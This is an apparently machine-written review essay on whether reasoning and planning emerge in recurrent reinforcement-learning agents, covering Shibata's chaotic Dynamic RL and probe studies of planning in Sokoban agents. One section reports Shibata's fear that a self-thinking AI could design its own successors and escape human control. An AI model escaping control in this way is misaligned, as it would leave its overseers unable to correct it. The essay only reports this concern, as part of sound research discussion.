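# Multi-step thinking and symbol processing in recurrent reinforcement-learning agents

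## What would count as thinking inside a recurrent agent

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by reward. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. Many such agents are recurrent neural networks, which carry numbers over from one step to the next, so their past affects their next output. *Functions that Emerge through End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Shibata, 2017) draws on some twenty years of work by Shibata's group in Japan to partly answer how much of human intelligence this training can produce without anyone designing it in. Memory, selective attention, prediction, exploration and communication had all emerged in recurrent networks, but not "thinking" or "symbol processing", which Shibata says need several state changes in a row.

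His prediction experiment is one example of the evidence. An object moved past the agent and became invisible for part of its path, which varied randomly between episodes. The network received 832 visual signals, 656 for the object and 176 for the agent, and a reward for catching the object. It received no indication that prediction would help. The agent learned to go to the front of its range, wait, and then move backwards with the object until it caught the object. During training the object sometimes changed direction while invisible, and the agent learned to wait near the middle, where it could still react.

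The results of these experiments did not depend on reward alone. Shibata chose the recurrent networks' starting weights carefully, for a reason that a small example below explains. His companion paper, *Communications that Emerge through Reinforcement Learning Using a (Recurrent) Neural Network* (2017), describes an experiment in which one network turned a camera image into two sounds and another used those sounds to steer a robot. The two networks could not learn this from scratch; the one producing the sounds first had to learn to drive the robot itself. Shibata also acknowledges that he examined each function only in a very simple task.

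### How the agent learns

The numbers that a recurrent network carries forward are its hidden state. In the simplest design, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, set out along with its later rivals, the new hidden state is

h(t) = tanh( W·x(t) + U·h(t−1) + b ).

Here x(t) is the current input and h(t−1) is the previous hidden state. W and U are tables of connection weights, b is a constant offset, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Learning changes W, U and b.

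Shibata's agents learn in a model-free way, by trial and error, without a built-in model that predicts how the environment will respond. Many of them have two parts, an actor that produces the action and a critic that estimates the value of the present situation, meaning the reward still to come, with distant rewards counting for less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this arrangement to a system of 1983 that learned to balance a pole. After each step the agent computes the TD error, the gap between the value it expected and the value it now estimates:

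TD error = reward + γ × (value of the new situation) − (value of the old one),

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the critic valued the old situation at 0.5. The step brings no reward but leads to a situation worth 0.8. The TD error is 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22, so the step went better than expected.

How the actor uses the TD error depends on the design. *New Reinforcement Learning Using a Chaotic Neural Network for Emergence of "Thinking"* (Shibata and Goto, 2017) describes a conventional version in which the actor outputs motor commands and the agent explores by adding random noise to them. Training moves the actor's output towards the noisy command the agent has just tried if the TD error is positive, and away from it if the error is negative. Backpropagation through time (BPTT) also trains the recurrent weights by passing error signals back through the network's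 earlier steps. In this design, even a useful internal step gets credit only through a later action that brings reward.

### Why remembering is easier than moving on

It is hard to say what would count as thinking even in a network with a single unit and no input. Its whole behaviour is h' = tanh(wh), where h is the present state, h' is the next state, and w is the weight of the unit's connection to itself.

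With w = 0.5, a state of 1 becomes 0.46, then 0.23, 0.11, 0.06, and so on towards zero. Any other starting value also decays towards zero, so the unit doesn't retain it.

With w = 2, a state of 0.1 becomes 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, and settles near 0.96. Any positive start ends there, and any negative start ends near −0.96. The unit therefore stores one bit, the sign of its starting value, for as long as it runs. Close to 0.96, each step shrinks a small disturbance to about a sixth of its size. A state that nearby states move toward in this way is called an attractor. This pull protects the memory, but it also prevents the unit from ever moving on to another state.

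Shibata's starting weights correspond to w close to 1. At this value, the unit isn't pulled strongly toward any particular state, and its current state fades very slowly, so 0.1 is still about 0.08 after a hundred steps. Learning can then turn this slowly fading state into a lasting memory. Error signals propagated back through time also fade slowly. Shibata and Goto say that forming memories is "not so difficult" with these starting weights.

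Change alone is easy to produce. With w = −2, the same unit flips between 0.96 and −0.96 forever, but it does so on every step regardless of the problem, and it takes no other values.

Suppose an agent has to pass through states A, B and C, in that order, while its input stays the same. Near A, the network must correct small errors, or they will build up along the way. But the state cannot settle at A, because it must move on to B. Shibata and Goto describe this as a need for two kinds of dynamics at once, convergence and transition. A single unit with a positive weight cannot combine them, because its state moves in one direction until it stops. A larger network can correct deviations to either side of a path while pushing the state along it. That alone would give only a fixed routine. For the sequence to solve a problem, what follows A must also depend on the problem. Such a sequence of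 hidden states, each leading to the next without new input, is a multi-step internal transition. Whether reward can teach a network to make useful ones is disputed.

### Three definitions of thinking

Shibata's idea of thinking has stayed roughly the same across his work. People can think while sitting still with their eyes closed and ears covered, and their thoughts do not change at random when they do. In *Dynamic Reinforcement Learning for Actors* (2025), he concludes that thinking requires "autonomous, rational state transitions, even without external triggers". He adds that some of these transitions should be unexpected, to allow for inspiration. As of 2025, he had not accepted that any function his agents had learned met this standard.

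This standard is demanding, and it is vague because Shibata offers no measure of "rational". Some of his results come close to meeting it. When the object in the capture task disappears, something in the hidden state presumably has to keep evolving until the object returns, but Shibata classes this as prediction, which he regards as different from thinking. A negotiation experiment, which he also describes in the 2017 companion paper, comes closer. Four agents, drawn at random from eight, had three chances to exchange one-bit signals before each chose one of two paths, and neighbours who chose the same path collided. In one case, the agents sent the same signals in the first two rounds. In the third, one agent changed its signal although its inputs had not changed, and the others then chose paths that avoided a collision. The agent's hidden state seems to have changed on its own. However,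 this is a single transition, not a chain of them, and it may have been chance, since the network's output set only the probability of each signal.

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, define thinking by its purpose. Informally, it consists of actions that neither produce reward directly nor affect the external environment, but lead the agent to a course of action that earns more reward later. Under this definition, the agent chooses to think, just as it might choose to turn left, and it can also choose to stop. The definition does not require the agent to look ahead.

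In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) define planning rather than thinking in general. In their definition, an agent plans if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. Earlier definitions in reinforcement learning usually required the agent to consult an explicit model of the environment. Bush and colleagues require only that it predict consequences in some way. Each of their conditions suggests an experiment, which makes theirs the easiest of the definitions to test.

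The definitions conflict on simple cases. If an agent runs through a long and sensible chain of internal states but does nothing with the result, Shibata could call that thinking, but the others could not, because the chain never affects behaviour. Hanna and Corrado would see a clear case of thinking in an agent that gives itself an internal cue and so switches from aimless wandering to a skill it already has. Bush and colleagues would not call this a plan, because the agent hasn't compared possible futures.

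An agent that works out a route, finds it blocked and takes another is planning by the standard of Bush and colleagues. Hanna and Corrado distinguish such cases from their own because the planning is part of the computation that produces an action, not an action the agent selects. Whether the agent meets Shibata's standard depends on how far the process runs without new observations driving it. A claim that thinking has or has not emerged therefore means little without a stated standard.

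### What counts as a symbol

Symbol processing needs its own definition, and Shibata's papers of 2017 do not give a full one. One workable definition is that a symbol is a discrete, reusable internal state that can fill different roles and that the network processes by the same rule in each. For example, a system that handles symbols can apply the rule "swap the two items" to turn "cup, key" into "key, cup". It can do the same for a pair that did not appear in training, or with "key" in first place when it appeared only in second place during training. To do so, it must temporarily link a role such as "first item" to whatever fills it, which researchers call variable binding. A network that has only learned the right answer for each familiar pair gives the same outputs in training but fails on new pairs.

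Shibata did obtain discrete signals in a 2005 experiment. A sender saw where a receiver stood on a ring and sent it two signals in succession, each with any value in a continuous range. The receiver then had to move to the sender. When the two trained without noise, the signals varied irregularly with the receiver's location, and the receiver still reached its goal in one step. When Shibata added noise to the signals during training, they became almost binary, and the pair settled on a two-bit code for which quarter of the ring the receiver was in, though the set-up did not require one.

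This result shows one way discrete signals can arise, though Shibata does not think it fully explains the discreteness of language. It meets only the part of the definition above that calls for discrete, reusable states. The receiver only had to connect four messages with four movements, and did not have to apply one rule to the same symbol in different roles.

### What a recurrent network can do in principle

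None of this reflects a limit on what recurrent networks can compute. In *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved that a finite recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so it can perform any computation a computer can. A network of 1,058 units can simulate a universal Turing machine.

The core of the proof is a way to store a stack of bits, of any height, in the activation of one unit. Siegelmann and Sontag write the stack as a fraction q in base 4, using the digit 1 for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1. Putting a 0 on top changes q to q/4 + 1/4, and putting a 1 on top changes it to q/4 + 3/4. Starting from an empty stack, where q = 0, adding a 1 and then a 0 gives 3/4 and then 7/16. To read the top bit, the network computes 4q − 2 and limits the result to the range 0 to 1. For 7/16 this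 gives 0, the last bit added. To remove this 0, the network computes 4q − 1, which returns q to 3/4. Two such stacks represent the parts of a Turing machine's tape to the left and right of its reading head, and the remaining units hold the machine's rules.

This is an idealisation, because every bit makes the fraction longer, so an unlimited tape needs unlimited precision. Weiss and colleagues estimate that 32-bit numbers run out of precision after about 15 stored zeros. The network must also be able to run for as long as necessary after it has read its input. With finite precision and a fixed amount of computation per input, a simple tanh network is only a finite-state machine. This limits the network less than it might seem to, because a finite-state machine can pass through a very long sequence of states, and human thinking presumably doesn't need infinite precision either.

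Learning is the harder constraint. Weiss and colleagues consider it unlikely that training would find such a carefully arranged construction, and in their own experiment training fell short on a much simpler task. They trained two common kinds of recurrent network, the LSTM and the GRU, to recognise strings of a's followed by equally many b's, with up to 100 of each. The LSTM learned to count and was correct up to 256 of each. The GRU began to accept strings with one b too many once there were more than 38 a's, well within its training range. Both networks learned from labelled examples, which provide a far richer signal than an occasional reward.

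The open question is therefore what agents learn, and from what starting point. There are four main views. Shibata holds that ordinary recurrent networks begin with the wrong dynamics, and that thinking has to develop from chaotic exploration. Bush and colleagues report that an agent trained only by reward on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban forms plans and acts on them, which is a reason to re-examine existing agents. Hanna and Corrado hold that the deciding factor is what the agent can do before it starts to think, because a thought helps only if it triggers a useful skill. The fourth view is that symbol processing will not come from reward and a general-purpose network alone, and that designers must build in some structure for binding contents to roles.

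## The case that thinking must grow out of chaotic exploration

Shibata believes the problem starts before learning begins. The usual recurrent network is initially convergent, meaning it settles into a stable state if left alone. The pull that protects its memories also makes each state hard to leave. The agent gets no reward for leaving a state at the wrong moment or moving to the wrong one, so it has little guidance towards a useful transition until it already has one that roughly works.

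His group met this difficulty in practice. Sawatsubashi, Samusudin and Shibata (2013), in *Emergence of Discrete and Abstract State Representation through Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to get through a series of rooms. It had to push a button to open a door, then do the same in the next room, and it got its reward in the third. A recurrent network learned the agent's movements together with Q-values, which estimate the reward to expect from each available action. An opening door changed the sensor signals only a little, but it changed what the agent should do next. The group hoped the network's hidden state would change abruptly when the door opened.

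The agent learned the sequence, and the jump appeared to some degree. Two hidden neurons took on discrete states that did not depend on the pattern in which the doors opened. The researchers also trained a version with separate networks for movements and Q-values, and the result suggested that the discrete states had formed because the agent needed them to estimate Q-values. Yet Shibata and Goto recall, without giving figures, that the learning was "very difficult".

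A related experiment was more encouraging. Samsudin, Sawatsubashi and Shibata (2012), in *Emergence of Multi-step Discrete State Transition through Reinforcement Learning*, gave a recurrent network a task with two switches and trained it only with rewards and punishments. A multi-step transition between discrete states emerged, carried by two types of hidden unit. When the agent reached the goal and got no reward, it went back and repeated the behaviour. A convergent network can therefore learn such transitions, so the diagnosis can only be that it seldom does. In both experiments, though, the agent kept moving and receiving new observations. Neither required a chain of internal states without new input, which is presumably harder still.

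### Chaos and wandering between states

Shibata's remedy is to begin with a network that does not settle. Chaos, in the mathematical sense, is change that follows a fixed rule with no randomness, but in which tiny differences grow quickly. The Lyapunov exponent is the natural logarithm of the factor by which a tiny difference grows in one step, averaged over many steps. For the single unit with w = 2 described earlier, each step near 0.96 shrinks a disturbance to about a sixth of its size, so the exponent is ln(1/6), or about −1.8. If the state stays within bounds, a positive exponent means chaos. With an exponent of 0.1, a difference of one millionth grows by about a tenth at every step and reaches a size of about one after 140 steps, when one path is of little use for predicting the other.

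A single tanh unit cannot be chaotic, because it always ends up at a fixed value or flipping between two, but a large network can be if its units have strong, random connections to each other. In *Chaos-based reinforcement learning with TD3*, Matsuki, Sakemi and Aihara (2024) control whether the network is chaotic with one number, g, which scales all the recurrent connections. When g is below 1, the influence of past inputs generally fades. As g rises past about 1, the network crosses the edge of chaos and begins to produce irregular activity of its own.

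Irregular activity is no use for thinking if the network never stays in any state for long. Shibata and Goto want something closer to chaotic itinerancy, which *Chaotic itinerancy within the coupled dynamics* defines as a series of chaotic transitions from one quasi-attractor to another. The network stays near each quasi-attractor for a while and then leaves. An ordinary associative memory, given part of a stored pattern, recalls the whole pattern and stays there, whereas a chaotic one can move on to another pattern. Shibata and Goto also cite recordings by Skarda and Freeman from the part of a rabbit's brain that processes smell, where activity became chaotic when the rabbit met an unfamiliar odour.

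### The hypothesis

In *Reinforcement Learning based on Internal-Dynamics-Derived Exploration Using a Chaotic Neural Network*, Shibata and Sakashita (2015) proposed that exploration is part of an agent's internal dynamics and could develop into thinking. Conventional agents explore by adding random noise to their movements, but people do not seem to. Someone at a fork in the road wonders whether to go left or right, and does not consider dancing or walking into the bushes. Shibata and Goto point out that this wondering, which happens before the decision, is a kind of exploration and a kind of thinking.

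From this they derive the hypothesis that "exploration grows into thinking through learning". At first, a chaotic network moves irregularly from state to state. Reward then makes the useful transitions more repeatable until they form channels through which the state flows. Because the agent already has these transitions, Shibata argues that this should be much easier than teaching a convergent network to move. He expects some chaos to remain. The state would then sometimes jump between channels, which he connects with inspiration, and the agent would go back to wandering when it meets something unfamiliar.

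A network can be chaotic overall and still converge on good transitions, because the Lyapunov exponent is an average. The network can shrink differences around one state and magnify them around another, or do both at the same state in different directions. Shibata thinks this freedom lets people be both rational and original, and that language models lack it because a single "temperature" setting controls all their randomness.

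The weak step in the argument is from "must not settle" to "must be chaotic". The unit with w = −2 described earlier never settles, but it is not chaotic. Its exponent is about −1.8 because it quickly corrects any departure from its two-step cycle. Wandering between states doesn't require chaos either. *Dynamical systems, attractors, and neural circuits* lists other causes, including random noise and slow processes such as the temporary weakening of active synapses. Shibata could answer that a fixed cycle leaves no room for the unexpected, and that learning cannot shape noise that comes from outside the network. Those are reasons to want chaos for inspiration, but they do not show that an agent needs it to get through a sensible sequence of steps, which was the original problem.

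### The first method and what it left untrained

A chaotic network explores without added noise, so it cannot learn by the usual method of comparing its output with the noisy command it tried.

The solution Shibata and Goto describe is to give each connection a second number, the causality trace C, which records the input that was arriving when the receiving neuron last changed its output. If Δx is the change in that neuron's output, the two updates are

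C(new) = (1 − |Δx|) × C(old) + Δx × input,

change in weight = learning rate × TD error × C.

Suppose that the trace C is 0, the input is 1, and the neuron's output rises from −0.2 to 0.2. C becomes 0.4 and stays there until the output changes again. A positive TD error ten steps later will therefore strengthen the connection, and the same input will raise the output slightly more next time. If the output falls by 0.3 before the error arrives, while the input is 0.5, C becomes 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.13, and most of the earlier record is gone. The trace gives credit to the inputs present at the last big change, without any backward pass through time.

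Shibata and Goto tested this on a simulated two-wheeled robot. One of its two sensors detected only the goal and the other only an obstacle, each with 72 cells covering all directions. Each episode started with the robot and the obstacle at random positions in a 20-by-20 field and lasted at most 1,000 steps. The robot received a reward for reaching the goal and a small penalty for a collision. At first, it wandered almost at random. After training, it reached the goal while avoiding the obstacle, even though nobody had reduced its exploration by hand, but it sometimes changed direction suddenly for no obvious reason. The Lyapunov exponent of the robot and its surroundings together fell gradually during training but stayed above zero, as the hypothesis predicts. In another obstacle task that Matsuki and colleagues describe, exploration that had looked like motor noise developed into a choice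 between routes around the obstacle, which is at least a step towards the choice a traveller makes at a fork in the road.

However, this method trained only the connections from the inputs to the hidden neurons and from the hidden neurons to the outputs. It left the recurrent connections at their random starting values, because training them "does not work well". Matsuki and colleagues attribute this difficulty to a conflict between forming the convergent dynamics that a task needs and keeping the chaos that drives exploration. The causality trace also rules out backpropagation and works poorly on complex tasks. Leaving the recurrent connections untrained is a serious gap, because they carry one hidden state to the next when the input does not change. If exploration is to grow into thinking, much of the growth has to happen in these connections.

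### Dynamic reinforcement learning

Shibata's method of 2025, Dynamic Reinforcement Learning, or Dynamic RL, does train them. It gives up the aim of moving a neuron's output in a particular direction. Instead, it adjusts how strongly each neuron reacts to small changes in its inputs, which he calls the neuron's sensitivity:

s = f′(U) × ‖w‖.

U is the neuron's total input, including a constant offset called the bias, and f′(U) is the slope of its output curve at U. ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. A tiny change in the inputs can change the output by up to s times as much, so a neuron with an s of 1.5 can amplify the change up to 1.5 times, while one with an s of 0.5 at least halves it.

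Two rules adjust the sensitivity, and at every step each hidden neuron uses one of them. Sensitivity adjustment learning applies when the neuron's running average of s has fallen below a target, 1.3 in the first task, and always raises s. It keeps the network from going dead. If the average is at or above the target, sensitivity-controlled reinforcement learning takes over:

change in weights = −(learning rate) × (TD error) × (gradient of s),

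where the gradient says how s would change with each weight. The bias follows the same rule. After a step that went better than expected, the neuron becomes less sensitive, so similar situations will lead to similar transitions. After a disappointing step it becomes more sensitive, and the next attempt is likely to go differently.

A neuron with weights of 1.2 and 1.6, a bias of 0, and inputs of 0.25 and 0.125 has a total input of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 and an output of tanh(0.5) = 0.46. The slope of tanh there is 1 − 0.46² = 0.79, and the length of the weights is √(1.44 + 2.56) = 2, so the sensitivity s is about 1.57. The gradient of s is 0.108 for the first weight, 0.447 for the second and −1.454 for the bias. Suppose the running average of s is also above 1.3, the TD error is 0.22, as in the earlier example, and the learning rate is 0.1, which is larger than Shibata's so that the effect is visible.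 The weights fall to 1.198 and 1.590, and the bias rises to 0.032. For the same inputs, the sensitivity falls to 1.52. A TD error of −0.22 would raise it to 1.62. If the running average had been below 1.3, the first rule would have raised the sensitivity whatever the sign of the TD error.

The output has moved as well, from 0.46 to 0.49 in the first case. Tanh is flatter near its limits of −1 and 1, so a neuron can become less sensitive by drifting towards a limit. This is probably one reason why, as Shibata reports, his agents' outputs often get stuck near their extremes, which makes fine control difficult.

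Neither rule specifies what the agent should do. The agent has to find a good transition by chance first, and the method then makes that transition easier to repeat. As good transitions become more common, the network spends more of its time in regions where training has made it less sensitive, so the effects of positive and negative errors don't cancel out. Each neuron can compute its own update from its inputs, weights and output, plus the TD error, which all neurons share.

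### Two tasks

In the first task, the agent moved around a walled 20-by-20 field and had to visit a subgoal before the final goal. It could see its own position but not that of either goal. A separate signal came on only while it was inside the subgoal, so it had to remember having been there. After 20,000 episodes, Shibata swapped the agent's two movement outputs, so that an attempt to go up and left, for example, sent it down and right. The agent then had another 20,000 episodes to adapt. He repeated the procedure 40 times for each learning method.

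Dynamic RL succeeded in 36 of the 40 runs. Learning failed in two of the others, and in the last two the agent took too many steps in a test. A conventional agent that explored with random noise and learned through BPTT succeeded in only about 40% of runs. But when Shibata added sensitivity adjustment, the rule that keeps neurons responsive, the conventional agent also succeeded in 36 runs. Before the swap, the two methods learned at a similar rate. Training the actor took about an eighth as much computation with Dynamic RL as with BPTT. The critic learned by BPTT in every case, so the agent as a whole still needed backward computation.

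The two methods differed most clearly after the swap. Dynamic RL learned faster than it had at the start of the run, while conventional learning was slower than it had been at the start. The swapped outputs tended to drive agents into two of the corners. In the first ten episodes after the swap in a sample run, the conventional agent finished in or near a corner eight times, and the Dynamic RL agent never did.

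Shibata traced this to a change in the dynamics. He made a copy of the agent, placed it a millionth of a unit away from the original, let both run without learning, and measured how quickly they diverged. The resulting exponent describes the network and its surroundings together. Just before the swap, it was slightly below zero for the new conditions, so the agent was not exploring them. Once the agent began missing expected rewards, the exponent rose quickly. When he stopped reward from adjusting the recurrent connections between hidden neurons, the exponent no longer fell as the agent learned, and recovery after the swap was slower, so training these connections helped here, unlike before.

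In the second task, the agent had to keep a heavy disc turning by rhythmically pushing and pulling a slider connected to it by a rod. Its actor received only four on-off signals, each switching on briefly as the disc passed a certain angle, and could not directly sense the direction or speed of rotation. The agent was rewarded for each turn in one direction and penalized for each turn in the other. Shibata swapped the two directions after 5,000 episodes. Dynamic RL had the highest success rate of the six methods he compared, followed by BPTT plus sensitivity adjustment. Dynamic RL reached about 30 turns per episode and needed about a fifth as much computation to train. Between 100 and 200 episodes after the reversal, the disc was already turning mostly in the newly rewarded direction.

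This second task is closer to the original problem, because the actor receives no signal for much of the time and its hidden state has to continue on its own. The actor learned an almost regular oscillation, which is useful for turning a disc but resembles the flipping unit more than a train of thought.

### How much of this depends on chaos

The result for the conventional agent with sensitivity adjustment fits the hypothesis least well. Its exponent started lower than that of Dynamic RL and stayed close to zero, yet it learned the navigation task just as reliably. Strong chaos at the start was therefore not necessary, and most of the gap between 40% and 90% comes from keeping the neurons responsive, which also helps keep error signals from vanishing as they propagate back through time.

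Faster recovery is better evidence, but Shibata compared Dynamic RL only with simple conventional methods. He left out later ones such as soft actor-critic, which rewards an agent for keeping its behaviour varied, because he thought a new method should be compared with basic ones. That is reasonable for a first test, but it leaves open whether an ordinary agent with better-managed noise would recover just as fast. Dynamic RL's performance also sometimes dropped suddenly during training, and its agents took longer routes in the tests because their exploration is part of the action itself and cannot be switched off.

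Matsuki, who has worked with Shibata on earlier chaotic agents, and his colleagues provide a partial check. They trained an agent to find a goal in a square field, using a fixed chaotic network of 256 units and training only its output connections with TD3, a modern learning algorithm. The agent succeeded without any added noise, and when the researchers moved the goal to the other side, it began exploring again and found it. An ordinary network with no noise or chaos failed even the first task. The agent learned reliably once g was above about 2, but very strong chaos slowed its adaptation to the new goal because its outputs had come to depend mainly on direct connections from the input that bypassed the chaotic network.

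They then replaced the chaotic network with random numbers. The agent still learned the first task but could not adapt when the goal moved, so chaos provided something that this form of randomness did not. But the chaotic network's activity also contained information about the agent's situation, which the random numbers lacked, so a standard TD3 agent with noise added to its actions would have been a fairer comparison. Matsuki and colleagues do not report how such an agent handled the moved goal. They acknowledge that chaos-based agents have yet to learn harder benchmarks, such as Atari games. Because the agent's recurrent connections never changed, the experiment supports chaos as a source of exploration but does not test whether exploration grows into anything else.

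No experiment so far has tested whether thinking grows out of chaotic exploration. Shibata sees a sign of it in his agents' transitions, which became less irregular and "more rational". But "rational" here means only that the transitions led to more reward than expected, and any agent whose exploration fades as it learns would show the same pattern. In the navigation task, nearly every move brings a new observation, and the agent needs to remember only one fact. Each episode began with five steps in which the networks ran while the agent stood still, but Shibata treats these as preparation and does not look for useful internal changes in them. He concedes that the paper "could not clearly show its critical advantages" for thinking.

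### Chaos in other trained networks

Work outside reinforcement learning gives some support to the idea of starting from chaos. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) reviews a training method called FORCE, which feeds a network's output back into it strongly enough to suppress chaos during learning. Networks with stronger recurrent connections, and so more initial chaos, learned faster and more accurately, up to the point where the feedback could no longer suppress the chaos. This supports only half of the hypothesis, because Shibata wants some of the chaos to remain.

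*Chaotic neural dynamics facilitate probabilistic computations through sampling* (Terada and Toyoizumi, 2024) shows that chaos can be useful in a trained network. The network received unreliable signals from two senses about which of five directions an object was in. The signals stayed the same for 200 steps, and at each step the network named one direction. Its task was to name each direction in proportion to its probability, so a direction that was 70% likely should be named in about 70% of the steps. As the network improved, its largest Lyapunov exponent rose from negative to positive. A small disturbance completely changed the order of its answers but hardly affected how often it gave each one.

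The network also learned a second task, in which it had to produce sequences of three outputs. Each output affected the probabilities of the next, and the input determined how. Under a constant input, the network passed through a long chain of internal states, with each next state depending on both the present one and the problem. Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to the multi-step internal transition that Shibata is seeking.

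However, the network learned from a score that a separate calculation produced by comparing its answers with the correct probabilities, not from reward in an environment, so the target was known in advance. Random perturbations guided the learning, and the researchers turned them off afterwards. The tasks also required variability, and Terada and Toyoizumi found that networks that settle are sufficient for tasks that do not. Contrary to the hypothesis, this network began just short of chaos and became chaotic as it learned, though the researchers report that starting from chaos could work better.

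Chaotic networks can also switch between whole patterns of behaviour. Inoue, Nakajima and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Designing spontaneous behavioral switching via chaotic itinerancy*, designed such switching into a network without using reward. Their result shows that a network can have the dynamics Shibata and Goto hope for, but not that an agent would discover them. Kurikawa and Kaneko (2011), in *Learning Shapes Spontaneous Activity Itinerating over Memorized States*, used a form of reinforcement learning to teach a network pairs of inputs and outputs. Without input, the network's activity came to wander among the memories it had formed. This leaves open whether an agent could use that wandering.

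*Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (Tomihari and Karakida, 2025) links chaos to reasoning more directly. It studies networks that repeatedly update their state using attention, the central mechanism in modern language models. The trained models that performed best when working through problems had exponents just above zero, at the edge of chaos. This is a correlation, and weak chaos in a trained model is little evidence of whether it had to begin with strong chaos. The result does fit Shibata's view that thinking is less irregular than exploration but still not convergent.

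### Shibata's call to stop

Shibata opens the 2025 paper by asking other researchers not to continue his work, and developers not to build software libraries for it, at least until people reach a consensus on the matter. He fears that an AI able to think for itself could make discoveries beyond human understanding, design its own successors and escape control. He also believes Dynamic RL has more potential for discovery than other AI techniques, including language models, whose creativity he thinks comes largely from human text.

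He admits that the warning may seem presumptuous for research still "taking baby steps", and his experiments give no sign that an agent trained this way is close to thinking. He also calls it a major contradiction to publish a method he wants nobody to develop, but says that someone else would have found it eventually and that he wanted to start a discussion. The paper describes the method in full, including the learning rates, but he withholds his list of the main challenges ahead and his ideas for solving some of them.

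## The case that internal planning has already emerged

Shibata looked for thinking in small agents with simple tasks and did not find it. Other researchers have looked inside a larger agent, trained by conventional reinforcement learning with no attempt to make it chaotic. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner is usually stuck there, and one careless push can make a level impossible to finish.

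Guez, Mirza and colleagues built this agent at DeepMind and described it in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). They generated hundreds of thousands of levels, each with four boxes and four targets on a 10-by-10 board whose outer ring was wall. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a little for every step.

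### A network shaped like the board

The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose hidden state has the same layout as the board. The state consists of many grids, called channels, each holding one number per square. To update a square, the network reads that square and its eight neighbours, using the same small table of weights, called a kernel, everywhere on the board. Information therefore spreads about one square per update, except through a shortcut that sends a summary of the whole grid to every square.

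The version that most later studies examine has three layers of 32 channels each. All three layers run in order, three times, before each action. Each of these runs is an internal tick. If f is one run through the layers, x(t) is the encoded view of the board and s(t−1) is the hidden state left over from the previous step, the new state is

s(t) = f( f( f( s(t−1), x(t) ), x(t) ), x(t) ).

The network thus performs nine layers of computation per action and carries the result into the next step. It learned by an actor-critic method like the one described earlier, without being given the rules of the game, a search procedure or any solved levels.

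Guez and colleagues took what they call a behaviourist approach, treating planner-like behaviour as evidence of planning. After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of unseen levels. An agent that simulates possible futures solved 84%, and a network whose structure mirrors a classical planning algorithm solved 56%. When the DRC was trained on levels with four boxes and tested on levels with seven, its performance fell by only 3.5%.

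In the most suggestive result, Guez and colleagues forced the agent to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while its network kept running. On levels of medium difficulty, it then solved about 5% more. The board had not changed during the wait, so the gain must have come from the extra computation.

This does not yet show that the agent forms a plan. A large collection of learned rules of thumb might also generalise well, and might improve with more time, if only because information about one side of the board takes several ticks to reach the other.

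### Reading and rewriting the plan

Bush and colleagues therefore looked for the plan itself in the hidden state of a DRC agent they had trained for 250 million steps. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a given fact from a network's hidden state. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it later in the level, and from which direction. The other predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and in which direction. Each probe had five possible outputs, the four directions and "never".

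A probe that can do a lot of computation might solve the puzzle on its own, so Bush and colleagues kept theirs tiny. Each probe had 160 weights and made its prediction about a square using only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square. These probes were far more accurate than similar ones that read the board directly. Letting them read the neighbouring squares as well hardly helped, which means that the network stores its prediction about a square at that square. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, most of the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets.

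They then made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels. During these thinking steps, the agent computes on an unchanged observation without acting on the world. The steps gave the network 15 extra ticks, over which the probes became more and more accurate at predicting what the agent would later do. This is a useful sequence of internal changes that no new input drives. Shibata had not reported anything like it, though this does not establish that it meets his full standard for thinking.

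A probe can also detect information that the network never uses. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues changed the hidden state and watched what the agent did. A probe has a list of 32 weights for each answer, and adding that list to the hidden state at a square makes the network represent that answer there. The researchers made 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or long route, and another 200 in which it could push the last box by a short or long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They added the list for "never" along the short route and the list for a direction at the start of the long one, and counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they added lists of similar size from untrained probes.

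| Layer changed | Agent routes, trained probe | Agent routes, random | Box routes, trained probe | Box routes, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between random probes, so a fair amount of disturbance can put the agent on the long route in some of these levels. The gap is still large everywhere except for box routes in the first layer.

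The timing of learning is also consistent with internal planning. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The copies whose plans the probes could read well also solved more levels when they had time to think.

### Fifty steps ahead, and playing for time

At about the same time, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied another DRC agent on harder levels. A probe for box pushes correctly predicted at least 90% of moves 50 steps ahead.

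Their interventions were a stricter test because they targeted single moves in ordinary difficult levels. Changing the planned direction of a box produced the intended push in 49% of cases. Many of the failures were pushes that would have trapped the box, and the success rate rose to 82.5% when a case counted as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. For the agent's own movements, the rate was only 20.7% even by this looser measure. Bush and colleagues achieved 90% or more, but they used simple, purpose-built levels and blocked a whole route at every step. The evidence that box plans control behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence that agent plans do.

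Six thinking steps at the start let the agent solve 4.7% more levels. In these additional levels, the agent without the extra steps had typically pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. The extra steps seem to help mainly by preventing a greedy first move that blocks the rest of the solution.

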